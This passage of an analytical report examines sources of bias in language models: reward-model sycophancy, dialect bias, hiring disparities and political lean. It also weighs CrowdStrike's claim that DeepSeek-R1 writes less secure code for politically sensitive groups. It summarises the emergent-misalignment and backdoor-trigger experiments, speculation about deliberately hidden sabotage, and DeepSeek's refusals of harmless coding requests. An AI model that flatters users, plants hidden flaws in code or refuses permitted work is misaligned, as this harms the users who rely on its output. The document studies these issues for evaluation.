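where β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 55 times out of 100 when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward difference is then ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreement increase by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would now agree 88 percent of the time.

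Real training may stop well short of this end point, but the calculation shows how a mild preference for agreement could produce a strong tendency to agree that nobody asked for. This tendency could also explain why models give conservative and progressive users different answers, as Törnberg and Schimmel suggest.

Reward models may also disadvantage a dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and on versions of the same text that a program had rewritten in African American English (AAE). The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average in AAE, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. For example, one model preferred a refusal when the request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English, but preferred the answer that supplied a PIN when the request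 read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also scored the standard English version of an answer higher than the AAE version. On 2,365 pairs written by people, however, six scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. The first result may have arisen because the converted texts sounded unnatural, since AAE speakers rated one of the conversion programs about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The second test is also limited, because the human-written texts were mostly tweets, which reward models rarely score. It's also unclear which version a reward model should score higher. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers preferred a chatbot that used standard English to one that used AAE.

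Reward models may contribute to dialect prejudice, but this has not been established. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and found no detectable effect of human feedback on covert bias.

### The overshoot hypothesis

Most finished chat models slightly favour Black and female job applicants, while human employers favour White ones. A popular explanation is that models pick up the employers' preference from pretraining text and post-training then overcorrects it. Gao and colleagues offer this explanation for the reversal they found after GPT-3.5-turbo, and suggest that better methods later brought the gap back towards zero. They call it a hypothesis and tested no base models. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also say that the cause is unclear and only hypothesise that post-training is responsible, in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published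 version of their study of teaching applications.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that every gender bias it detected in six models favoured women, and it too proposes overcorrection as a possible explanation. It suggests that a clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained version, or check whether women also have the advantage in stereotypically male occupations.

Two studies have made the first comparison. Each had ten pairs of base and finished models choose between two candidates. Bone and colleagues used names and graduation years as cues. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status in the résumé (*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, 2026). The table shows how each trait changed a candidate's chance of selection, in percentage points. The last two columns apply Wang and colleagues' published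 odds to two evenly matched candidates.

| Trait | Bone: base | Bone: finished | Wang: base | Wang: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Female | +2.0 | +3.1 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Over 45 | −2.1 | −5.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Disabled | not tested | not tested | −0.9 | −2.2 |

On average, the base models had almost no racial preference in either study, and they slightly favoured women in both. If the overshoot hypothesis were right, they would clearly favour White and male candidates.

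In the study by Bone and colleagues, the average racial shift of 1.5 points came almost entirely from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose gaps against Black applicants shrank to about zero, with little or no overshoot. The base versions of both models hardly responded to applicants' qualifications, so their initial gaps may not reflect anything like an employer's judgement. Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo, moved the other way, from a 2-point advantage for Black applicants to none.

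Wang and colleagues found that post-training made a small existing advantage for Black candidates about five times as large. The weights on education, experience, grades and skills also grew, by factors of 3.4 to 4.5, so race became only 1.1 to 1.5 times as important relative to those qualifications as it was before. Much of the fivefold increase may occur because base models choose almost at random, while post-trained models follow the task.

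The penalties for older and disabled candidates are harder to reconcile with overcorrection, which should have helped these groups. For disability, Wang and colleagues point to the post-training data. In the safety part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, disability came up nearly as often as race or gender, but texts arguing for a group's equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 percent rarer than for race. This could help explain why post-training hurt disabled candidates while it helped women and Black candidates, but three groups are too few to establish a pattern. The explanation also doesn't fit the difference between race and gender, since race had more of these texts but women gained more than Black candidates across the ten pairs.

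Bone and colleagues traced the age penalty in Olmo 3 through the model's published training stages. The penalty rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during fine-tuning on example answers and hardly changed afterwards. The same stage made the model much better at matching applicants to jobs. The penalty may therefore be a by-product of learning to judge applicants, though we can't tell from one model whether this is typical.

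Post-training may change how a model acts on its associations more than it changes the associations themselves. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared eight post-training versions of a smaller Olmo 3 and found that the neurons (simple processing units) encoding social bias were almost the same across them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that post-training generally raised the level of expertise in models' answers but largely preserved how demographic groups ranked.

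Outsiders cannot rule out overshoot in the commercial models that Gao and colleagues tested, because they have no access to the base versions of most of them. For models whose base versions are public, there is evidence that post-training affects hiring decisions, but little evidence that it reversed a preference for White applicants.

### How a model acquires a political lean

A political lean in training text can lead to a disparity on a task that doesn't ask for political opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news and social media posts from the left or the right. The models' answers to the Political Compass Test generally moved towards the politics of the new text. When the researchers then trained the different versions to detect hate speech, left-leaning versions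 tended to be better at spotting attacks on minorities, and right-leaning ones at spotting attacks on groups such as White people and men. But the researchers chose one-sided text, so the experiment doesn't show how far an ordinary mixture of web pages would shift a model's politics.

Evidence from ordinary models points to both pretraining and post-training as sources of political lean. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites Ceron and colleagues (2026), who found that pretraining data already reflect political orientations, and Faulborn and colleagues (2025), who found that base models are often fairly neutral while their assistant versions lean further left on economic and cultural issues. However, base models may only appear neutral, because random answers also score near the centre of a political scale. Post-training could then reveal an existing lean by teaching the model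 to answer the question, without adding any politics.

Training for accuracy may also shift a model's politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using data from which they had tried to remove political content. When these models scored pairs of left- and right-leaning political statements, the left-leaning ones tended to score higher, especially with larger models. The effect was strong on climate and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Left-leaning statements on climate may more often match the scientific consensus, but that explanation is less convincing for unions. A developer who rewarded only truthfulness could therefore move a model to the left without intending to.

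### When narrow training spreads

The causes described so far involve training on large amounts of varied material. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no political views and no hostile remarks.

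The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 percent of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions and in most other models the researchers tried.

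Two control experiments help explain the result. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. One interpretation is that the misaligned model learned to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users, and carried this role over to other subjects.

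The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That version gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions mostly when the trigger was present. So a trigger planted for one behaviour can also cause others that nobody planned.

The experiment shows that training can produce a behaviour that is absent from the training examples, which is why CrowdStrike has suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause of its DeepSeek-R1 results. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces disparities between groups, because its training examples were harmful by design and it did not vary the user's identity.

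### Accident, side effect and sabotage

The word "unintended" covers cases that differ in what the developer chose. If a model links nursing with women because web pages do, the disparity is close to an accident, although the developer chose to train on those pages. The makers of C4 deliberately used a block list to remove documents with certain words, and the loss of African American English was a side effect of that policy. Sabotage differs from both cases because its aim is to treat a group worse.

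Haq and Saldías suspect that Gemma 3's evasive answers to users who state their identity are a side effect of policy. They propose that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words but not to dialect. However, they did not examine the training, and adding any profile at all accounted for most of the increase in evasions.

A side effect can become harder to excuse once it has been reported. According to Deas and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that C4's block list disproportionately removed AAE. A developer who uses the list today can know about this effect and accept it. That is more serious than causing it by accident, but it still isn't sabotage, because the aim is to remove offensive text. Some policies are also not neutral between groups. If a developer trains a model to stop rejecting Black applicants and it starts to prefer them, the developer intended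 the direction of the change but not its size.

The audits of names, dialect and politics can't tell these cases apart, because most of them examine only what a model produces. To judge intent, an investigator would need other evidence:

- the training examples, filters and instructions to raters, to see whether any of them link the cue to worse treatment
- versions of the model from before and after the suspected stage, and ideally one trained without it
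- internal test results and messages that reveal whether the developer knew about the disparity, and why it released the model anyway

Outsiders rarely have any of this for a commercial model. Of the five model families Wang and colleagues studied, only Olmo 3 had fully open training data, and Deas and colleagues could not examine the training text for GPT-4o or Llama 3. Even the full training data might not settle the question. Das and colleagues built their topic trigger from ordinary questions paired with hostile answers, which in a large collection could pass for the work of prejudiced writers.

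## A claim tested against the baseline: DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Outsiders can download and test DeepSeek-R1 but don't have its training records, so claims about a hidden trigger rest on what the model writes. The main evidence comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that the model wrote flawed code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

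### Fifty tasks and 121 prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a paired audit of code. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They kept the tasks fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The basic version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". To this they added an organisation or setting, a place or group, or both, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". The additions were irrelevant to the tasks. Each model gave 30,250 answers, from five runs of each task under each of 121 system prompts. The researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not interfere.

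With the basic prompt, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give overall rates for these groups or describe the statistical test.

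CrowdStrike also reports that when DeepSeek-R1 wrote code to process PayPal payments for a Tibetan financial institution, it put secret values directly in the program and produced invalid PHP. The output still included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur group, using a prompt with many sensitive words. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35 percent of the sites stored passwords insecurely. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for it.

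Another language model scored the code in each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike does not state which scores counted as vulnerable. A human analyst checked 85 answers and found that the model had identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy, or eight errors. The published F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms, implies that at least 31 of the 85 answers were vulnerable. That share is nearly twice DeepSeek-R1's baseline rate, so the sample may have included code from weaker models, or the check may have counted milder flaws.

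Because there were fewer checked answers than prompts, nobody can tell whether the judge made the same errors with and without the political words. If seeing the word "Tibet" made the judge slightly stricter, that alone would create a gap. CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid these words from the judge.

### Two baselines

*The Washington Post* had reported the experiment two months earlier. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the newspaper's account at length. DeepSeek's code for industrial control systems had flaws in 22.8 percent of answers, and in 42.1 percent when the Islamic State was to run the systems. Code for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong was "somewhat more apt" to be of low quality. DeepSeek refused 61 percent of requests for the Islamic State and 45 percent of those for Falun Gong.

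The September and November figures start from different baselines. The 22.8 percent is the rate for an industrial control system with no place or group named, while the 19 percent is the rate with nothing added at all. They probably come from the same run, because the refusal rate for Falun Gong is the same in both accounts, and 22.8 and 27.2 percent are both whole numbers of answers out of 250 (57 and 68). If so, the rise of 8.2 points has two parts:

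27.2 − 19.0 = (22.8 − 19.0) + (27.2 − 22.8) = 3.8 + 4.4

Mentioning an industrial control system accounts for 3.8 points, and only the remaining 4.4 came from adding Tibet. The example in the November report also combines a political word with industrial control, the setting that already had the highest rate in the September figures. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked particularly bad results, and noted that CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings.

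Requests involving the Islamic State produced a much larger rise, to 42.1 percent, which is 19.3 points above the same setting without a group. This is poor evidence of Chinese political influence, because Western models also refuse to help the Islamic State, and a model with ordinary safety training might well refuse most such requests and give weaker help with the rest. The rate may also reflect an unusual mix of tasks. It doesn't match any whole number of answers out of 250, which suggests that CrowdStrike left out refusals, and DeepSeek may have refused some kinds of task more than others.

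### Whether chance could explain the Tibet result

The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is 8.2 points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 answers per prompt. If those answers were independent, and the 19 percent comes from the basic prompt alone, then

standard error = √(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.038

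z = 0.082 ÷ 0.038 ≈ 2.2

Here z is the number of standard errors between the observed gap and zero. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 percent of the time, so the result passes an ordinary significance test. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 1 to 16 points.

However, CrowdStrike could compare 120 prompts with the basic one. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons requires a z of about 3.5, which the Tibet prompt would have reached only with a rate of about 33 percent. Even if the added words had no effect, we should expect one or two of the 120 prompts to show an increase of 8.2 points or more. All the comparisons also depend on a single baseline, a weakness shared with the persona study by Gupta and colleagues. Against the industrial control baseline of 22.8 percent, the z for Tibet falls to about 1.1, which is not significant even without a correction.

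The answers are not really independent, because they come from the same 50 tasks. This could make the evidence stronger or weaker.

Pairing could strengthen the evidence, because comparing each task with itself removes the variation between tasks that often produce flaws and tasks that rarely do. For the neutral requests in Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study, scanners flagged all 25 programs for one task, 4 of 25 for each of two others, and none for the remaining six. If CrowdStrike's tasks were equally uneven, pairing would roughly halve the standard error and raise z above 4, so the result would remain significant after the correction.

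Clustering could weaken the evidence. The rise amounts to about 20 extra flawed programs out of 250, and four tasks that went from always secure to always flawed would account for all of them. That would be very weak evidence about code in general. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found both effects in one dataset. The difference between their neutral and full industry prompts had a p-value of 0.24 when they ignored the tasks and 0.044 when they compared within tasks, but two of the nine tasks produced the whole decrease.

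CrowdStrike may have based its significance claim on a better test than this one. Its list has 12 general settings and nine places or groups, each counting "none" as an option, and 13 named organisations. The total of 121 prompts fits a design that combined every general setting with every place or group and used the named organisations alone (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). If CrowdStrike used that design, Tibet appeared in 12 prompts and about 3,000 answers. The difference between these answers and those for the same 12 settings without a place or group would have a standard error of only about one point. If CrowdStrike made that comparison and found a clear rise, the evidence for an effect of Tibet would be much stronger than its published example.

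### Attempts to find the effect again

A direct attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce CrowdStrike's result. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz and a colleague in a research training programme tested the model with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, using 20 tasks with five runs each. A language model scored the code, and they saw no noticeable difference. Simpler yes-or-no questions about specific flaws gave the same result.

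This failure is weak evidence against the original finding. At CrowdStrike's rates, a test with 100 answers per condition would find a real rise of 8.2 points statistically significant less than a third of the time. The scoring also rated 85 percent of the code from the control prompt as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was insecure. CrowdStrike's baseline rate was 19 percent, which suggests that the rate depends strongly on the choice of tasks and on the judge.

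The pair also saw no noticeable difference on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of tests by Meta and CrowdStrike in which a scanner rather than a language model checks the code. If each condition had 282 programs and the baseline rate was near 19 percent, this test would have detected a rise of 8.2 points about two-thirds of the time. This null result is therefore more informative than their earlier one, but not decisive. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details and that neither member of the pair has a background in security.

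In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested newer models with CrowdStrike's form of system prompt. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares code for a US government agency with code for an unspecified user. The vulnerability score for the agency's code was 130 percent higher with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent higher with MiniMax M2.5 and 5 percent higher with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was unchanged with Kimi K2.5 and 18 percent lower with Claude Opus 4.6.

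These figures have no confidence intervals and come from a small sample. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. That is an average of about 7.5 programs for each combination of the five models and 27 user descriptions. The example prompt for the comparison asks for an administration console. If the comparison used only that task, each percentage could be based on 15 or fewer programs per condition.

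Booz Allen also tested prompts about Tibet, Falun Gong and Uyghurs but published no flaw rates for them, so its results neither confirm nor contradict CrowdStrike's main finding. They do show that an American model's output changed, in the favourable direction, when the prompt stated a client. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that the firm sells AI evaluation services. Booz Allen's report recommends banning Chinese models from American government and critical infrastructure.

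### Refusals

CrowdStrike's result for refusals is much clearer. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Even with only 250 answers, 45 percent is more than 14 standard errors from zero, so correcting for multiple comparisons would not change the conclusion.

In some of the refusals, the model's written reasoning first described Falun Gong as a sensitive group and then contained a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". Because the researchers used the model without DeepSeek's external filters, the behaviour must come from its weights.

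China's content rules are a plausible source. They require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. DeepSeek could have trained the model to avoid certain subjects in its final answers, and the avoidance could then have spread to harmless coding requests. The behaviour of a later model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, gives some support to this explanation. According to Booz Allen, its reasoning mentioned China's ban on Falun Gong before it declined to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation.

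Refusals of this kind resemble a backdoor in that a developer probably trained them on purpose and a particular subject triggers them. But the user can see a refusal and go elsewhere, whereas secretly insecure code would do damage only if the user didn't notice the flaw. Evidence that DeepSeek trained its models to avoid Falun Gong is therefore not evidence that it trained them to sabotage the group's software.

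The refusals also depend on the wording. When gersonkroiz told DeepSeek-R1 that it worked for a company promoting Falun Gong's ideology, the model still completed the programming tasks. It began to refuse only after the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Across American government tasks on subjects sensitive in China, Booz Allen found average refusal rates of 8 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 32 for Kimi, 54 for Qwen and 80 for MiniMax, compared with 2 percent for Claude. But Booz Allen also states in its technical appendix that every Chinese model refused the China version of these tasks in all cases, which contradicts the 8 percent figure for DeepSeek.

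### What CrowdStrike concluded and what the press reported

In September, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts offered three explanations for the flawed code. DeepSeek might be sabotaging disfavoured groups on government orders. The model might have learned from poorer code associated with regions such as Tibet. Or it might infer for itself that a rebellious region should get bad code. By November, CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggested instead that this was emergent misalignment, in which training in the Party's values taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad qualities, and the association then affected its code.

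The mechanism CrowdStrike describes is closer to the learned associations in the dialect studies than to the original emergent misalignment experiment, which used deliberately harmful training examples. CrowdStrike presents this mechanism as speculation and did not test it. If CrowdStrike is right, a Western model might also write worse code for groups that its training text describes in hostile terms.

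Much of the coverage was less cautious. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the American policy institute FDD, suggests intent in its title. FDD also wrote that the model added vulnerabilities only after its reasoning had ended, and took this as evidence that poor training data was not the cause. CrowdStrike had described that sequence when the model refused requests, not when it wrote flawed code.

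Other reports changed the numbers or what they referred to:

- The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* applies "nearly twice as many flaws" to the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan. Only the Islamic State figure was nearly double.
- TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* has half of all politically sensitive prompts leading to refusals. CrowdStrike's 45 percent concerned Falun Gong alone.
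- VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* turns a rise of up to 50 percent in the share of vulnerable answers into a count of bugs, and "injects" suggests a deliberate act.

CrowdStrike's own use of the terms "triggers" and "kill switch" probably encouraged such readings. Booz Allen also wrote that it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally, but Fox News reported Booz Allen's results under the title *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, which suggests hidden sabotage.

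### Size and shape against the baseline

The table sets CrowdStrike's results beside changes in models that nobody suspects of having a planted trigger.

| Model and change in the prompt | Outcome | Rates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: nothing added, then industrial control in Tibet | Vulnerable code | 19.0% to 27.2% | +8.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1: industrial control, then the same in Tibet | Vulnerable code | 22.8% to 27.2% | +4.4 |
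| DeepSeek-R1: industrial control, then the same for the Islamic State | Vulnerable code | 22.8% to 42.1% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B: industry vocabulary, then full industry setting | Flagged code | 21.1% to 10.6% | −10.5 |
| GPT-4: tweet in standard English, then in African American English | Convicted | 35.3% to 49.8% | +14.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B: no profile, then a user who says he is Black | Evaded request | 4% to about 28% | about +24 |
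| DeepSeek-R1: Falun Gong | Refused to write code | 45%, against almost none in Western models | about +45 |

The 14.5-point gap in convictions shows that a seemingly irrelevant cue can shift an ordinary model's decisions by that much. It doesn't show that an 8.2-point rise in vulnerable code is normal, because a court verdict and a security flaw are different kinds of outcome. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study of Gemma's code is a closer comparison, but its full industry setting also changed some of the tasks, and changing only the vocabulary made almost no difference overall.

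In Gupta and colleagues' study, the code GPT-oss-120b wrote for the worst-affected developer profile had 48 percent more security issues than the code it wrote for the neutral prompt. That is similar to CrowdStrike's relative increase, but the increase per program was only about two percentage points. A stable rise of 8.2 points would therefore be large for code security, while the 4.4-point rise seen with Tibet would be less unusual. But this baseline is weak because it comes from only two studies, neither of which used political words.

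CrowdStrike could have supplied a better comparison, because it ran the same 121 prompts on Western models. It published those models' rates without the added words, one of which Uren gives as 16 percent, but not how much their rates varied from word to word. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 27.2 percent would be unsurprising if a Western model ranged from 12 to 24 percent over the same prompts, but would stand out if that model stayed between 15 and 17 percent. FDD wrote that the sensitive terms could cause small declines in Western models too, but gave no figures.

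Code for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong was less secure, which fits a political motive but fits equally well with an association learned from Chinese text hostile to them. The effect of industrial control systems has no obvious political explanation. Tom's Hardware adds that the most secure code in the test was for American clients, which would be odd if the aim were to sabotage China's main rival.

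The effect on code is also a matter of degree. CrowdStrike stresses that the words lower the security of DeepSeek-R1's code on average, but do not make it insecure every time. It found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which shows that the effect can pass between models through training text. A planted behaviour could spread the same way.

Planted triggers in published demonstrations, such as Anthropic's gibberish backdoor, usually have much larger effects. But a developer who wanted to avoid detection could choose a weaker effect. If a model made one in ten of its otherwise secure programs insecure, its rate of insecure programs would rise from 19 percent to 27.1 percent, almost exactly CrowdStrike's result. The modest size of the effect therefore can't rule out sabotage, but an accidental association might also produce an effect of this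 size.

CrowdStrike could answer most of the open questions about the size of the effect by publishing its flaw and refusal counts for every prompt, task and model. A new test would need about 1,500 independent answers per condition to detect the 4.4-point effect of Tibet alone, and it should include disliked groups with no connection to China. If CrowdStrike combined its prompts in the way the total of 121 suggests, it already has twice that many answers about Tibet from each model.
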